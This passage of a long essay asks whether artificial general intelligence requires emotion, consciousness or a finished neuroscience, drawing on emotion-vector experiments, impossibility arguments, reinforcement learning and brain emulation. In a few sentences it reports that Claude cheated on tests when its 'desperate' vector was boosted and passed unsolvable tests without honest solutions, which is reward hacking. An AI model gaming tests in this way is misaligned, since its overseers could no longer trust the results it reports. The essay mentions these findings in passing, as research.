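
The readings overlap, since a concept learned from human writing could also become a useful control signal. They still make different predictions.

| Experiment | Functional emotion | Learned concepts | Useful control structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost "afraid" partway through a long task. | Attention, length of reasoning and caution change together, as in a frightened person. | Words and choices that people associate with fear change, and little else does. | Attention, reasoning and caution change together in ways that suit the task. |
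| Remove the emotion vectors during hard but solvable tasks. | The model reacts less to pressure, for better or worse. | It gets worse at emotional writing but not at the tasks. | It is slower to abandon failing plans and misses more deadlines. |
| Train an agent on many goals and deadlines, with no human text. | No human-like emotions appear. | No emotion concepts appear. | Signals of urgency and failure appear anyway. |

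Removing the emotion vectors would be the most direct test of whether general intelligence needs them. The tasks should include dead ends, interruptions and conflicting goals, as in Simon's argument. Researchers would also need to remove unrelated patterns of the same size for comparison, because almost any damage to a model may make it worse. If the model persisted with failing plans only when the emotion vectors were removed, that would be good evidence that it uses them for control.

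An agent trained without human text could not learn such signals by imitating emotional people, so training one would test whether competence produces them. The agent could learn in a simulated world where supplies run out and dangers appear without warning. If it developed an internal signal that spread widely and changed its priorities when a plan was failing, the result would support Chandaria and colleagues, even if the signal looked nothing like fear or anger.

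Neither outcome would give much support to the claim that the need for emotion is delaying AGI. If the control reading is correct, ordinary training has already produced some of what emotion does, without a settled theory of emotion. If Claude has only concepts of emotions, it has learned to do a wide range of work without having emotions. A pessimist could reply that current models are not yet AGI and that the abilities they lack require emotion. That is possible, but the pessimist would have to say which abilities those are and why a better control signal would not supply them.

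### Handling other people's emotions

A manager telling an employee that he has lost his job needs to predict how he will feel and choose her words accordingly. A system that could not do this would fall short of most definitions of AGI, since it is part of the cognitive work people do. But understanding an emotion is different from having it. A surgeon can know that a patient is terrified without being frightened herself, and staying calm may help her operate better.

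Language models do well on tests of this understanding. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence. In a typical question, a man's colleague has stolen his idea and is receiving the credit, and the test-taker has to identify the man's most effective response. Talking to his manager is a better answer than quietly resenting the colleague or stealing the idea back. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when psychologists developed them.

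A model might do well because the questions or similar ones were in its training data. Schlegel and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 to write new versions of the tests, and gave both versions to 467 people. The new tests were about as difficult as the originals. This suggests that the model had learned more than a list of answers, although it could still have drawn on a great deal of similar material. The tests are also easier than real situations because they describe what is happening in words and offer a few possible responses, while a real manager may have to notice from a pause that someone is upset.

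Showing emotion can interfere with a task. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a robot more personable when it apologised and showed emotion, but took significantly longer to finish their work with it. The Anthropic study gives a similar example with Claude, in which a user claimed to paint disasters before they happened and was afraid to paint. The unmodified model politely explained how coincidences can mislead people and suggested a way to test the claim. When the researchers boosted the "loving" vector, the model called the paintings "a profound gift". This warmer answer might have pleased the user more, but it encouraged the belief that was causing the fear.

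The same study makes it harder to separate understanding emotions from having them. The "desperate" vector came from stories about fictional characters, so it is part of how the model represents other people's desperation. Yet boosting it made the model itself more likely to cheat. In people, the two can be separated more clearly. Patient S.M. could say which colour came before the blast of a horn, although her body did not react to the colour. Nobody has yet shown whether engineers could stop a language model from acting on desperation without making it worse at recognising desperation in a user.

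## Whether a mind must be understood before it can be built

Even if AGI needs emotion or consciousness, slow progress in neuroscience would delay it only if nobody could build a mental capacity until scientists had explained how brains produce it.

The history of technology gives little support to the premise that a mind must be understood before it can be built. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot determined how much work an engine can get from heat. Brewers made beer for thousands of years without knowing that yeast was alive. Anyone who accepts the premise has to explain why building a mind would require prior understanding when making engines and beer did not.

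### The argument that a brain is too complex to model

The most detailed explanation comes from Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, and that engineers will never give a machine even the general intelligence of a crow. In simplified form, their argument runs:

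1. An AGI must have intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To write that software, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

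Steps 2 and 3 are a strict version of the premise, in which understanding a brain means having a mathematical model of it. Most people who cite the state of neuroscience expect it only to delay AGI, but if no such model can ever exist, this version of the premise rules AGI out for good.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system "complex" if it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, responds differently in different contexts, and may develop in ways that no fixed set of variables can describe. A nuclear reactor is complicated but not complex in this sense, because engineers can predict its behaviour from equations as long as it is under control.

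Such systems are also non-ergodic, meaning the average over many cases at one time differs from what happens to a single case over a long time. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow Ole Peters's example of a gambler who tosses a coin repeatedly. Heads multiplies all her money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6.

Average growth per round across many gamblers = ½(1.5) + ½(0.6) = 1.05

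Typical growth per round for one gambler = √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

If everyone starts with $100, the expected holding after 100 rounds is about $13,150, because a few extremely lucky people account for nearly all the money. A gambler who tosses 50 heads and 50 tails ends up with 52 cents.

Landgrebe and Smith see a related problem in machine learning. During training, developers measure a program's average error on n examples:

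training error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the program's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. A low training error is a reliable sign of good results on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. People keep encountering situations unlike earlier ones, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of past situations is adequate.

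Non-ergodicity is a real problem, but it does not by itself prevent a machine from coping. A short program could do well in the coin game by staking only a quarter of its money each round. With 50 heads and 50 tails, it would turn $100 into about $186 without predicting any toss. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the coin game is much simpler than real complex systems, and its rules never change. But people do cope with a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, think human brains manage this by physical means, and brains do it without anyone supplying a complete mathematical model of the world.

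They deal better with two general arguments that AGI must be possible. The first is that brains are physical, and a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. They reply that engineers would first have to specify the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. The second relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. They reply that the theorem guarantees that the right settings exist, not that training will find them. Both replies are sound. They show that neither argument gives engineers a way to build AGI, though there may still be one.

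In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) apply the same reasoning to consciousness, saying that machines will never be conscious because nobody can model consciousness mathematically. But if their main argument works, it rules out AGI whether or not AGI needs consciousness, so findings about consciousness would add nothing to it.

### Rapaport's reply

The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport rejects step 2 in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). In his view, AGI researchers want a system that does what a mind does, but it need not work in the same way. For example, two programs can alphabetize a list of names by entirely different procedures. Human abilities also vary widely, and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

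Rapaport also thinks Landgrebe and Smith demand too much reliability. They want self-driving cars to be as dependable as a mathematical proof, but people are not that dependable either. He thinks the test should be whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He adds that every useful model leaves things out. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would fly worse than one who thought only about temperature and pressure.

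Rapaport also finds step 4 ambiguous. "Nobody can model a complex system" might mean that nobody knows how to, or that nobody ever could. Mathematicians have proved some impossibilities of the second kind. For instance, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith say their claim is of this kind, but they offer no comparable proof. They point to the failure of existing methods, and to physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg who doubted that better ones would be found.

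Landgrebe and Smith have since answered that they never required perfection. They say nobody can model even a parrot's response to an unfamiliar situation, exactly or approximately. This answer avoids part of Rapaport's criticism, but it makes their argument easier to test. If even rough models are impossible, programs should do badly at any task that depends on a complex system's behaviour.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that AGI is impossible because it would need to emulate how people behave in dialogue. They argued that no program can do this because there can be no mathematical model of that behavior. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes an essay that credits today's AI with general intelligence, partly because of such abilities.

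Landgrebe and Smith still maintain that language models understand nothing and only reproduce patterns from their training text. That may be true, but their 2019 argument was about behaviour. They could also say that a model is a worse conversational partner than a thoughtful person, but that is a weaker claim than their original one, that no program could converse.

Rapaport compares people who make the impossibility argument to someone who says that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. The comparison identifies the weakness in step 2, which is the assumption that there is only one route. But it favors AI, because we already know that rockets can reach the moon, and we don't yet know of an equivalent for AGI. Rapaport shows that the impossibility argument fails, but not how hard AGI would be to build.

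### Different hardware for the same job

David Marr's three levels of explanation give a more general reason to doubt that engineers must wait for neuroscience. They separate the problem a system solves from its procedure and its physical parts. In Marr's example of a cash register, the problem is addition, the procedure is to add the digits column by column, carrying when necessary, and the parts may be gears or chips. A child with a pencil can follow the same procedure using a brain. One machine that played noughts and crosses was made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. Similarly, finding out which neurons make a mouse freeze need not show engineers how a robot should respond to danger.

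Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different physical structures can produce the same mental state or ability. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in people and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that hunger and pain probably also work this way, since mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all have them despite having very different brains.

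The levels are not completely independent, however. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed a procedure by which people might judge depth from the slightly different images in their two eyes, but gave it up as an account of human vision when experiments on people counted against it. Those experiments showed only that the brain uses a different procedure, so a computer could still use theirs.

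Some famous examples of multiple realisability are also weaker than they look. Experimenters redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see. According to Polger, sceptics point out that these ferrets saw much less well than ordinary ones. The rewired region had also developed some of the anatomy of a normal visual area, so its new task seems to have shaped its structure.

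In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues, like Seth, that information processing in brains is bound up with metabolism, so something that did everything neurons do might have to be very much like them. A computer could in theory simulate the chemistry, but simulating even one interaction between proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computation. Some simulations may be impossible in the time and space available. Energy is another constraint, since a human brain runs on only about 20 watts.

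This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to copy a whole brain onto ordinary chips. But Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about building specific abilities, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter to each one. AGI lies between these two cases. It needs a very broad range of abilities, but it doesn't need to do everything a brain does, such as grow or repair itself. Nobody knows whether that breadth requires a process that only living tissue can carry out efficiently.

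### Training without understanding

Training gives engineers a way to build something without knowing how the finished product will work. Suppose a program multiplies whatever number it receives by w, which starts at 1. Its developers want it to double numbers, but they never tell it the rule. They give it the number 3 and the right answer, 6, and apply this correction:

new w = old w + 0.1 × (right answer − program's answer) × input

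The program first outputs 3, which is 3 too low, so w rises by 0.9 to 1.9. Its next output is 5.7, and w rises to 1.99. After another correction, w is 1.999, and the program very nearly doubles any number it receives.

A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and its developers may discover only later what those numbers do together. The workspace that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude arose through training, without anyone designing it, much as brains arose through evolution.

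But training requires some way to tell whether an answer is good. The toy program needed the right answer each time. For a language model learning to predict text, the next word is the right answer. In mathematics, a program can check each step of a proof. Decisions whose effects take years to appear, such as whether to close a factory or whom to promote, are much harder to score. Evolution's signal, survival and reproduction, was extremely slow, and evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals.

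A poor training signal can also teach a program the wrong behaviour. A program rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without solving the underlying problem. Claude passed tests this way when Sofroniew and colleagues gave it ones that no honest solution could pass. Training reduces the need to understand the mechanism, but developers still have to know what they want and how to recognise it.

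### What the two fields measure

Even a major discovery about consciousness or emotion may be hard to turn into a forecast about artificial general intelligence, because researchers who study these subjects measure reports, bodily reactions and brain activity, while AI developers mostly measure whether a system has completed a task. If the Cogitate team had found the second burst of activity that workspace theory predicted in the prefrontal cortex, the theory would have had more support, but no one could have used that result to calculate how many more tasks a machine could do.

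Some brain research measures performance, including Sackur and Dehaene's arithmetic experiment and Damasio's work with patients who passed intelligence tests but made bad decisions. These studies are more relevant to AGI than studies that only locate brain activity, because they identify tasks that people do badly when something is missing. But using them to predict anything about machines still requires assuming that a machine would have to do those tasks in the same way.

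### The comparison with flight

Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's version of a popular comparison: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Aeroplanes do not flap their wings, and engineers built them without a complete biology of birds. Fredkin meant that people could likewise build a machine that thinks better than they do without understanding everything about themselves.

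Marr said that nobody could understand bird flight by studying feathers alone, because the shape of a wing makes sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. The builders of aeroplanes needed some of that knowledge too. In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright tested about 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel to measure the lift each shape produced. Their idea of twisting the wings for balance came partly from watching birds. The history of flight is therefore evidence that builders don't have to explain the animal first, but it doesn't show that they can succeed without understanding the problem.

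AI has no theory as good as aerodynamics. An aeronautical engineer can calculate whether a wing will support a given weight before anyone builds it. AI developers can often predict how much a larger model's average error will fall, but they are much worse at predicting which new abilities it will have.

It is also easier to tell whether a machine can fly than whether it has general intelligence, because researchers still disagree about how to define AGI. And aeroplanes do only part of what birds do. An airliner can't land on a branch, find its own fuel or heal a damaged wing. Builders could leave those abilities out because nobody counted them as part of flying. AGI has to cover most of the cognitive work people do, so its builders can leave out much less.

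### What AI can do in late 2026

Recent AI has been very successful in mathematics. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) calls them the two big open problems in the field. One solution is a faster kind of method for linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as how much of each crop to grow with a certain amount of land and water. The number of arithmetic steps the method takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. The other solution disproves a conjecture about the shortest route along the edges of a many-sided shape from one corner to another, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed the disproof.

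Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail when they meet sequences absent from their training material. Machine solutions to previously unsolved mathematics problems are strong evidence against a broad version of that prediction, because the answers could not have been in the training data. But Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, and that their argument is mainly about open-ended situations.

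Progress in software is harder to measure. Landgrebe and Smith discuss SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in published programs. The best models were scoring nearly 80% when OpenAI stopped reporting results in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions, which would make scores too low, but models could also reproduce some reference solutions from memory, which would make scores too high. On SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and draws on code that is not public, leading models initially scored about 23%. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that such benchmark problems do not show that AGI is impossible.

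Results from workplaces avoid some of these problems. He and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the company did not later reverse a larger share of them. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study in which AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

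The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the breadth that AGI requires. It measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Just over a year later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This is a large improvement, though the model still fell short of the professionals on more than half of the projects.

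Models also often fail to recognise what they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In many jobs, a person who guessed this often would soon lose colleagues' trust.

Developers made these advances without a settled theory of consciousness or emotion, which still doesn't exist. They trained models on text and on tasks whose results they could check. Some of their methods came from brain research, but developers could use them without knowing which theory of consciousness was right or whether a rat that freezes feels fear.

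A defender of the premise could object that this record includes only what engineers have built so far, and that the remaining abilities may be the ones that require understanding consciousness or emotion. The record does not rule this out, but it suggests a simpler explanation, which is that developers mainly lack good training signals for those abilities. AI has done especially well where a program can check the answer, as in a formal proof, and less well where someone has to judge a whole project. The defender would have to show that models fail particularly often on work for which people rely on feelings, even when the training signal is good.

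### Why ignorance does not make AGI near either

Even if engineers can build a mind without understanding one, it does not follow that AGI is close, because other obstacles may remain. Newcomen built a working steam engine without a theory of heat, but alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold without a theory of atoms, and failed. Both projects lacked a theory, so no one could have used that lack to predict which would succeed.

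The lack of a theory of consciousness should make little difference to forecasts of AGI, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by a certain date. She also thinks the chance that scientists would still lack a theory of consciousness today was 90% if AGI will arrive by that date, and 95% if it won't. The lack of a theory then multiplies her odds by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which lowers her forecast from 50% to just under 49%. If the two percentages were swapped, her forecast would rise to just over 51%.

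She would learn more by finding out why Claude Fable 5.2 failed on most of its freelance projects. If most failures came from small mistakes that further training could correct, AGI would look closer. If most came from its inability to learn a client's preferences over several months, and longer training did not help, AGI would look further away.

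## Where brain research has contributed to machine learning

Faster progress in neuroscience could speed up AI, even though slow progress need not hold it back. AI researchers have borrowed from brain research before, and some think they should borrow much more. The best-known success concerns reward, which is close enough to emotion that the example ought to support the view that studying emotion matters to AGI.

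### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

A rat looking for food in a maze may take a wrong turn and not reach the dead end until many steps later. It then has to work out which turn was the mistake. A program that learns from rewards has the same difficulty. In the early 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a way round it, called temporal-difference learning. The program keeps an estimate of how much reward is still to come, and at each step it checks that estimate against what it finds one step later:

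δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, V is its estimate of future reward, and δ is the error in that estimate. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things are going better than the program estimated, so it raises V(now). The program can therefore learn that a turn was bad as soon as its estimate of future reward falls, long before it reaches the dead end. V is the value function that Ilya Sutskever compared with emotion.

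Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that this equation closely matches the activity of certain neurons in the monkey midbrain that release the chemical dopamine. In one experiment, a monkey learned to touch a lever for a drop of fruit juice when a small light came on. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and no more juice will follow.

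| Event | r | V(next) | V(now) | Error δ | What the dopamine neurons did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before the monkey has learned to expect it | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Fired a burst after the juice |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Fired a burst after the light |
| Juice arrives as predicted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Did not respond |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Fired less than usual at the moment the juice was due |

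The last row is the most impressive because nothing happens at that moment and the light came on more than a second earlier, so the neurons must be receiving a prediction of both whether and when the juice will come. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Montague recalled that journals rejected the first paper on the monkey data seven times before it appeared in 1996.

Sutton and Barto developed their learning algorithm more than a decade before anyone matched it to dopamine. They were inspired by animal behavior. For example, if a light always comes before food, a rat learns to expect food when it sees the light. If an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking, and they explained it by proposing that animals learn only when something surprises them. The inspiration for the algorithm therefore came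 from animal psychology, not brain recordings. Much of the later influence went from AI to neuroscience. Montague, King-Casas and Cohen (2006) organized their review of decision-making research around a family of machine-learning models that scientists had used to design brain-imaging experiments and predict their results.

It is also doubtful how much of this work concerns emotion. In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (2015), Schultz describes emotion as one of several effects of reward, along with learning, approach and choice. He connects the prediction error with learning, and notes that emotions are difficult to investigate in animals. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats still licked their lips normally at a sweet taste after losing nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. If that reaction is a sign of pleasure, the dopamine signal is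 not the pleasure itself.

The signal captures only part of valence, namely whether things are going better or worse than expected. In the 1997 data, a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not set off the burst that juice did. The signal is also a single number, so it does not distinguish between kinds of reward. Schultz and colleagues warned that an agent learning only from this signal might approach food when it was thirsty. They concluded that other parts of the brain must keep track of what the reward was. Solms concludes that each kind of bodily need must feel different, but they did not conclude this about kinds of reward.

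They also reported that a simple model of this kind matched people's choices in card games like the Iowa gambling task, which is further evidence that people can choose well in these games without relying on bodily warnings.

### Learning the whole range of outcomes

The value V is an average, so it does not measure risk. A certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 have the same average, but the difference would matter to a person choosing between them. Distributional reinforcement learning tracks the whole range of possible rewards.

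One way to do this is to use many units that react differently to good and bad surprises. Suppose each unit raises its estimate when the reward is higher than predicted and lowers it when the reward is lower. A unit that gives three times as much weight to good surprises will end up with an optimistic estimate. For the gamble, it stops changing, on average, at the value v where the two pulls balance:

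3 × ½(10 − v) = 1 × ½(v − 0), so v = 7.5

| Unit | Estimate for a certain 5 | Estimate for the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as much weight on bad surprises | 5 | 2.5 |
| Equal weight | 5 | 5 |
| Three times as much weight on good surprises | 5 | 7.5 |

The units' estimates agree when the reward is certain and differ when it is risky. If the gamble then pays 6, an amount it has never paid before, the error is −1.5 for the optimistic unit but positive for the other two. If the brain works this way, the same reward should produce a positive error in some dopamine neurons and a negative error in others.

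Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard found such neurons in 2020, using recordings from mice given rewards of seven sizes. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises the evidence. The neurons switched from a negative to a positive response at different reward sizes. They also weighted good and bad surprises differently, and those that weighted good surprises more heavily tended to have higher switching points, as in the table. The researchers could use the neurons' combined responses to reconstruct the range of rewards the mice had received. The findings do not explain how the neurons come to differ, and there is more than one proposed explanation.

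*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys, so the pattern is not confined to dopamine neurons or to rodents. But the algorithm again came before the brain data. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* notes that AI and machine-learning researchers pioneered the approach, and that DeepMind used it in 2017 to play Atari games better.

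In both cases, AI research predicted something about the brain. This should make neuroscientists more confident that they can explain learning and may reassure engineers that their methods are worth pursuing. But engineers didn't need the discoveries about the brain to build the algorithms.

### What engineers have borrowed

Convolutional networks, which made computers good at recognising images, draw more clearly on brain research. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex of cats that responded to an edge at a particular angle and place. Other neurons responded to the same edge anywhere within a wider area, as if combining the first group's signals. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a computer model in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this kind to read handwritten digits.

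A convolutional network applies the same small edge detector across the whole picture. Brains have no obvious way to do this, because a neuron cannot copy its connections to another neuron elsewhere in the cortex. Engineers kept the idea of detecting edges locally and left out the biology that did not suit a computer. They also did not need a theory of conscious vision, since the idea came from Hubel and Wiesel's recordings in anaesthetised cats.

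Neuroscience's contribution to experience replay is less clear. A program learning a video game sees thousands of nearly identical frames in a row and may forget what it learned from earlier parts of the game. To counter this, DeepMind's 2015 Atari program stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them. DeepMind's researchers compared this to the way the hippocampus replays recent events while an animal rests. But Long-Ji Lin had proposed experience replay for machines in 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, owes less to neuroscience, as Google researchers introduced it in 2017 to improve machine translation.

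Some researchers think AI has borrowed too little from neuroscience. In 2023 Anthony Zador and colleagues, including LeCun, argued that most of human intelligence rests on abilities that animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years, such as moving about and handling objects. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a living one. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam. This would be a good test of physical skills that are still difficult for machines. It is relevant to AGI if the definition of AGI includes physical work, which DeepMind's 2023 definition leaves out, or if a system needs a body to learn other things.

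The best opportunity to borrow from brain research may be in continual learning, which means learning new things without losing what one already knows. People do this every day, but GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories. According to a 1995 theory, people manage this by recording events quickly in the hippocampus and absorbing them slowly into the cortex.

In 2017 a DeepMind team drew on evidence that the brain protects the connections that store old skills. Their program estimated how much each of its adjustable numbers mattered to earlier tasks, then made the important ones harder to change while it learned a new task. In 2025 Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google compared language models to amnesia patients who cannot form new memories, and built a model whose parts update at different speeds.

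If such work solves the problem, research on memory will have brought AGI closer. That would support neuroscientists who think their field matters to AI, but it would give little support to the claim that AGI cannot be built without a theory of emotion or consciousness. Emotional events are easier to remember, and a brain may use emotion to decide what to store, but an engineer could start with a simpler rule, such as storing whatever the program predicted badly.

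### Copying a whole brain

Facts about brains would matter most if artificial general intelligence were pursued through whole-brain emulation. An emulation is a computer model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces what goes on inside it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on a woman's diary. The language model could imitate her style, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

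Researchers would first record the activity of a living brain. They would slice and image the brain after death to produce a connectome, a map of every neuron and connection. They would then use the recordings and the connectome to build a model. They have made the most progress with small animals.

| Animal | Connectome | Neurons recorded at once | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half of the nervous system | Reproduces some basic behaviour in a simulated body |
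| Fruit fly | Complete adult maps | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain models predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | Mostly models of particular circuits |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% | Detailed models of parts of the cortex |
| Human | A cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | Human-scale runs with very simplified neurons |

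The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion of a human would cost $8.6 trillion. These figures are probably too low at current prices, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. The images of one human brain would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

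Recording a brain's activity is harder than imaging its structure, because researchers can spend years imaging a preserved brain but have to record from a living one while it works. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that researchers emulating mammal brains will have to infer what neurons do from a map of their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

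Research on emotion could be important for simulating brains. Most connectomes show which neurons connect but contain little information about the chemicals that change how those neurons behave, and most simulations omit these chemicals too. In 2024 David Anderson's group reported that the persistent activity behind aggression in mice depends on signalling by two such chemicals, oxytocin and vasopressin. A simulated mouse built only from the wiring might therefore lack a lasting state of aggression, and researchers would not be able to tell from the wiring map that anything was missing.

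Such a finding bears on AGI even if intelligence does not require emotion, because anyone copying the brain has to copy the parts that matter, and emotion research helps identify them. But this helps only if AGI comes from brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. For now it looks like a slow alternative that would become important if the other routes failed.

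### Byrnes's programme for brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects engineers to copy the brain's learning methods without copying any particular brain. He wrote the forum post that called building brain-inspired AGI "infinitely easier" than understanding the brain. In his account, the cortex and several other large regions start with very little knowledge and learn during a person's life. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate drives, such as hunger, curiosity and the desire for other people's approval, which supply the rewards that guide what the rest of the brain learns.

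On this view, an engineer needs the learning method, which may be fairly simple, but not the enormously complicated adult brain it produces. The engineer also has to choose some drives. Byrnes thinks a few, such as curiosity, may be necessary for general intelligence. Others, such as compassion, are not, and the engineer could replace them with drives no animal has, such as a desire to increase a bank balance.

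Research on the hypothalamus, such as Anderson's experiments, might reveal how an innate drive works. Byrnes thinks the social drives are the most important to understand, because they affect whether an AGI would care about people. If he is right, this part of emotion research bears more on whether AGI will be safe than on when it will arrive.

Byrnes also thinks such a system would be conscious whether or not anyone wanted it to be. In *Thoughts on AGI consciousness / sentience*, he argues that an agent able to invent technology must keep finding better ways to brainstorm, plan and learn, which requires it to examine how its own attention works. He agrees with Graziano that people's descriptions of consciousness come from the brain's model of its own attention, so he expects the agent to describe its experience as people do, for the same reasons. One reader objected that "consciousness"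 lumps together many properties that happen to occur together in humans, and that future AIs will have some of them and lack others.

Even if Byrnes is right, consciousness would not delay AGI, because it would come with the abilities that engineers were already trying to build. It is less certain that they will build AGI the way he expects, as a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses a model of the world to plan. Language models have since become much more capable by learning mainly from human text, although their developers now use reinforcement learning as well.

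### The brain as an existence proof

The brain shows that a physical object weighing about 1.4 kilograms can be generally intelligent. It does not show how long engineers will take to build such an object, or whether one without emotions and experiences could do the same work. Every known example of general intelligence is a living human being who has both.

People have tried to get more out of the comparison by estimating how much computing the brain does. Joe Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. One of his methods counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons:

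| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Computer operations needed per signal | 1 | 100 |
| **Operations per second** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

Using several methods, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

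A faithful copy of a human brain would probably need more computing power than Carlsmith's central figure, because it has to reproduce the neurons' activity as well as its results. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple simulation of a mouse brain needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second for each neuron. At the same rate, a human brain would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They consider memory a bigger obstacle than speed. A single leading chip is fast enough to simulate the mouse brain, but the model takes up one or two terabytes, which would fill four to seven chips with 288 gigabytes each.

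Carlsmith's estimate once had a large role in forecasting. In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra used it to estimate when training a human-level AI would become affordable. She compared the training to a human childhood, among other things. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ operations by age 30. She also compared it to all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Both figures are based on the brain, but the second is about 10¹⁷ times the first.

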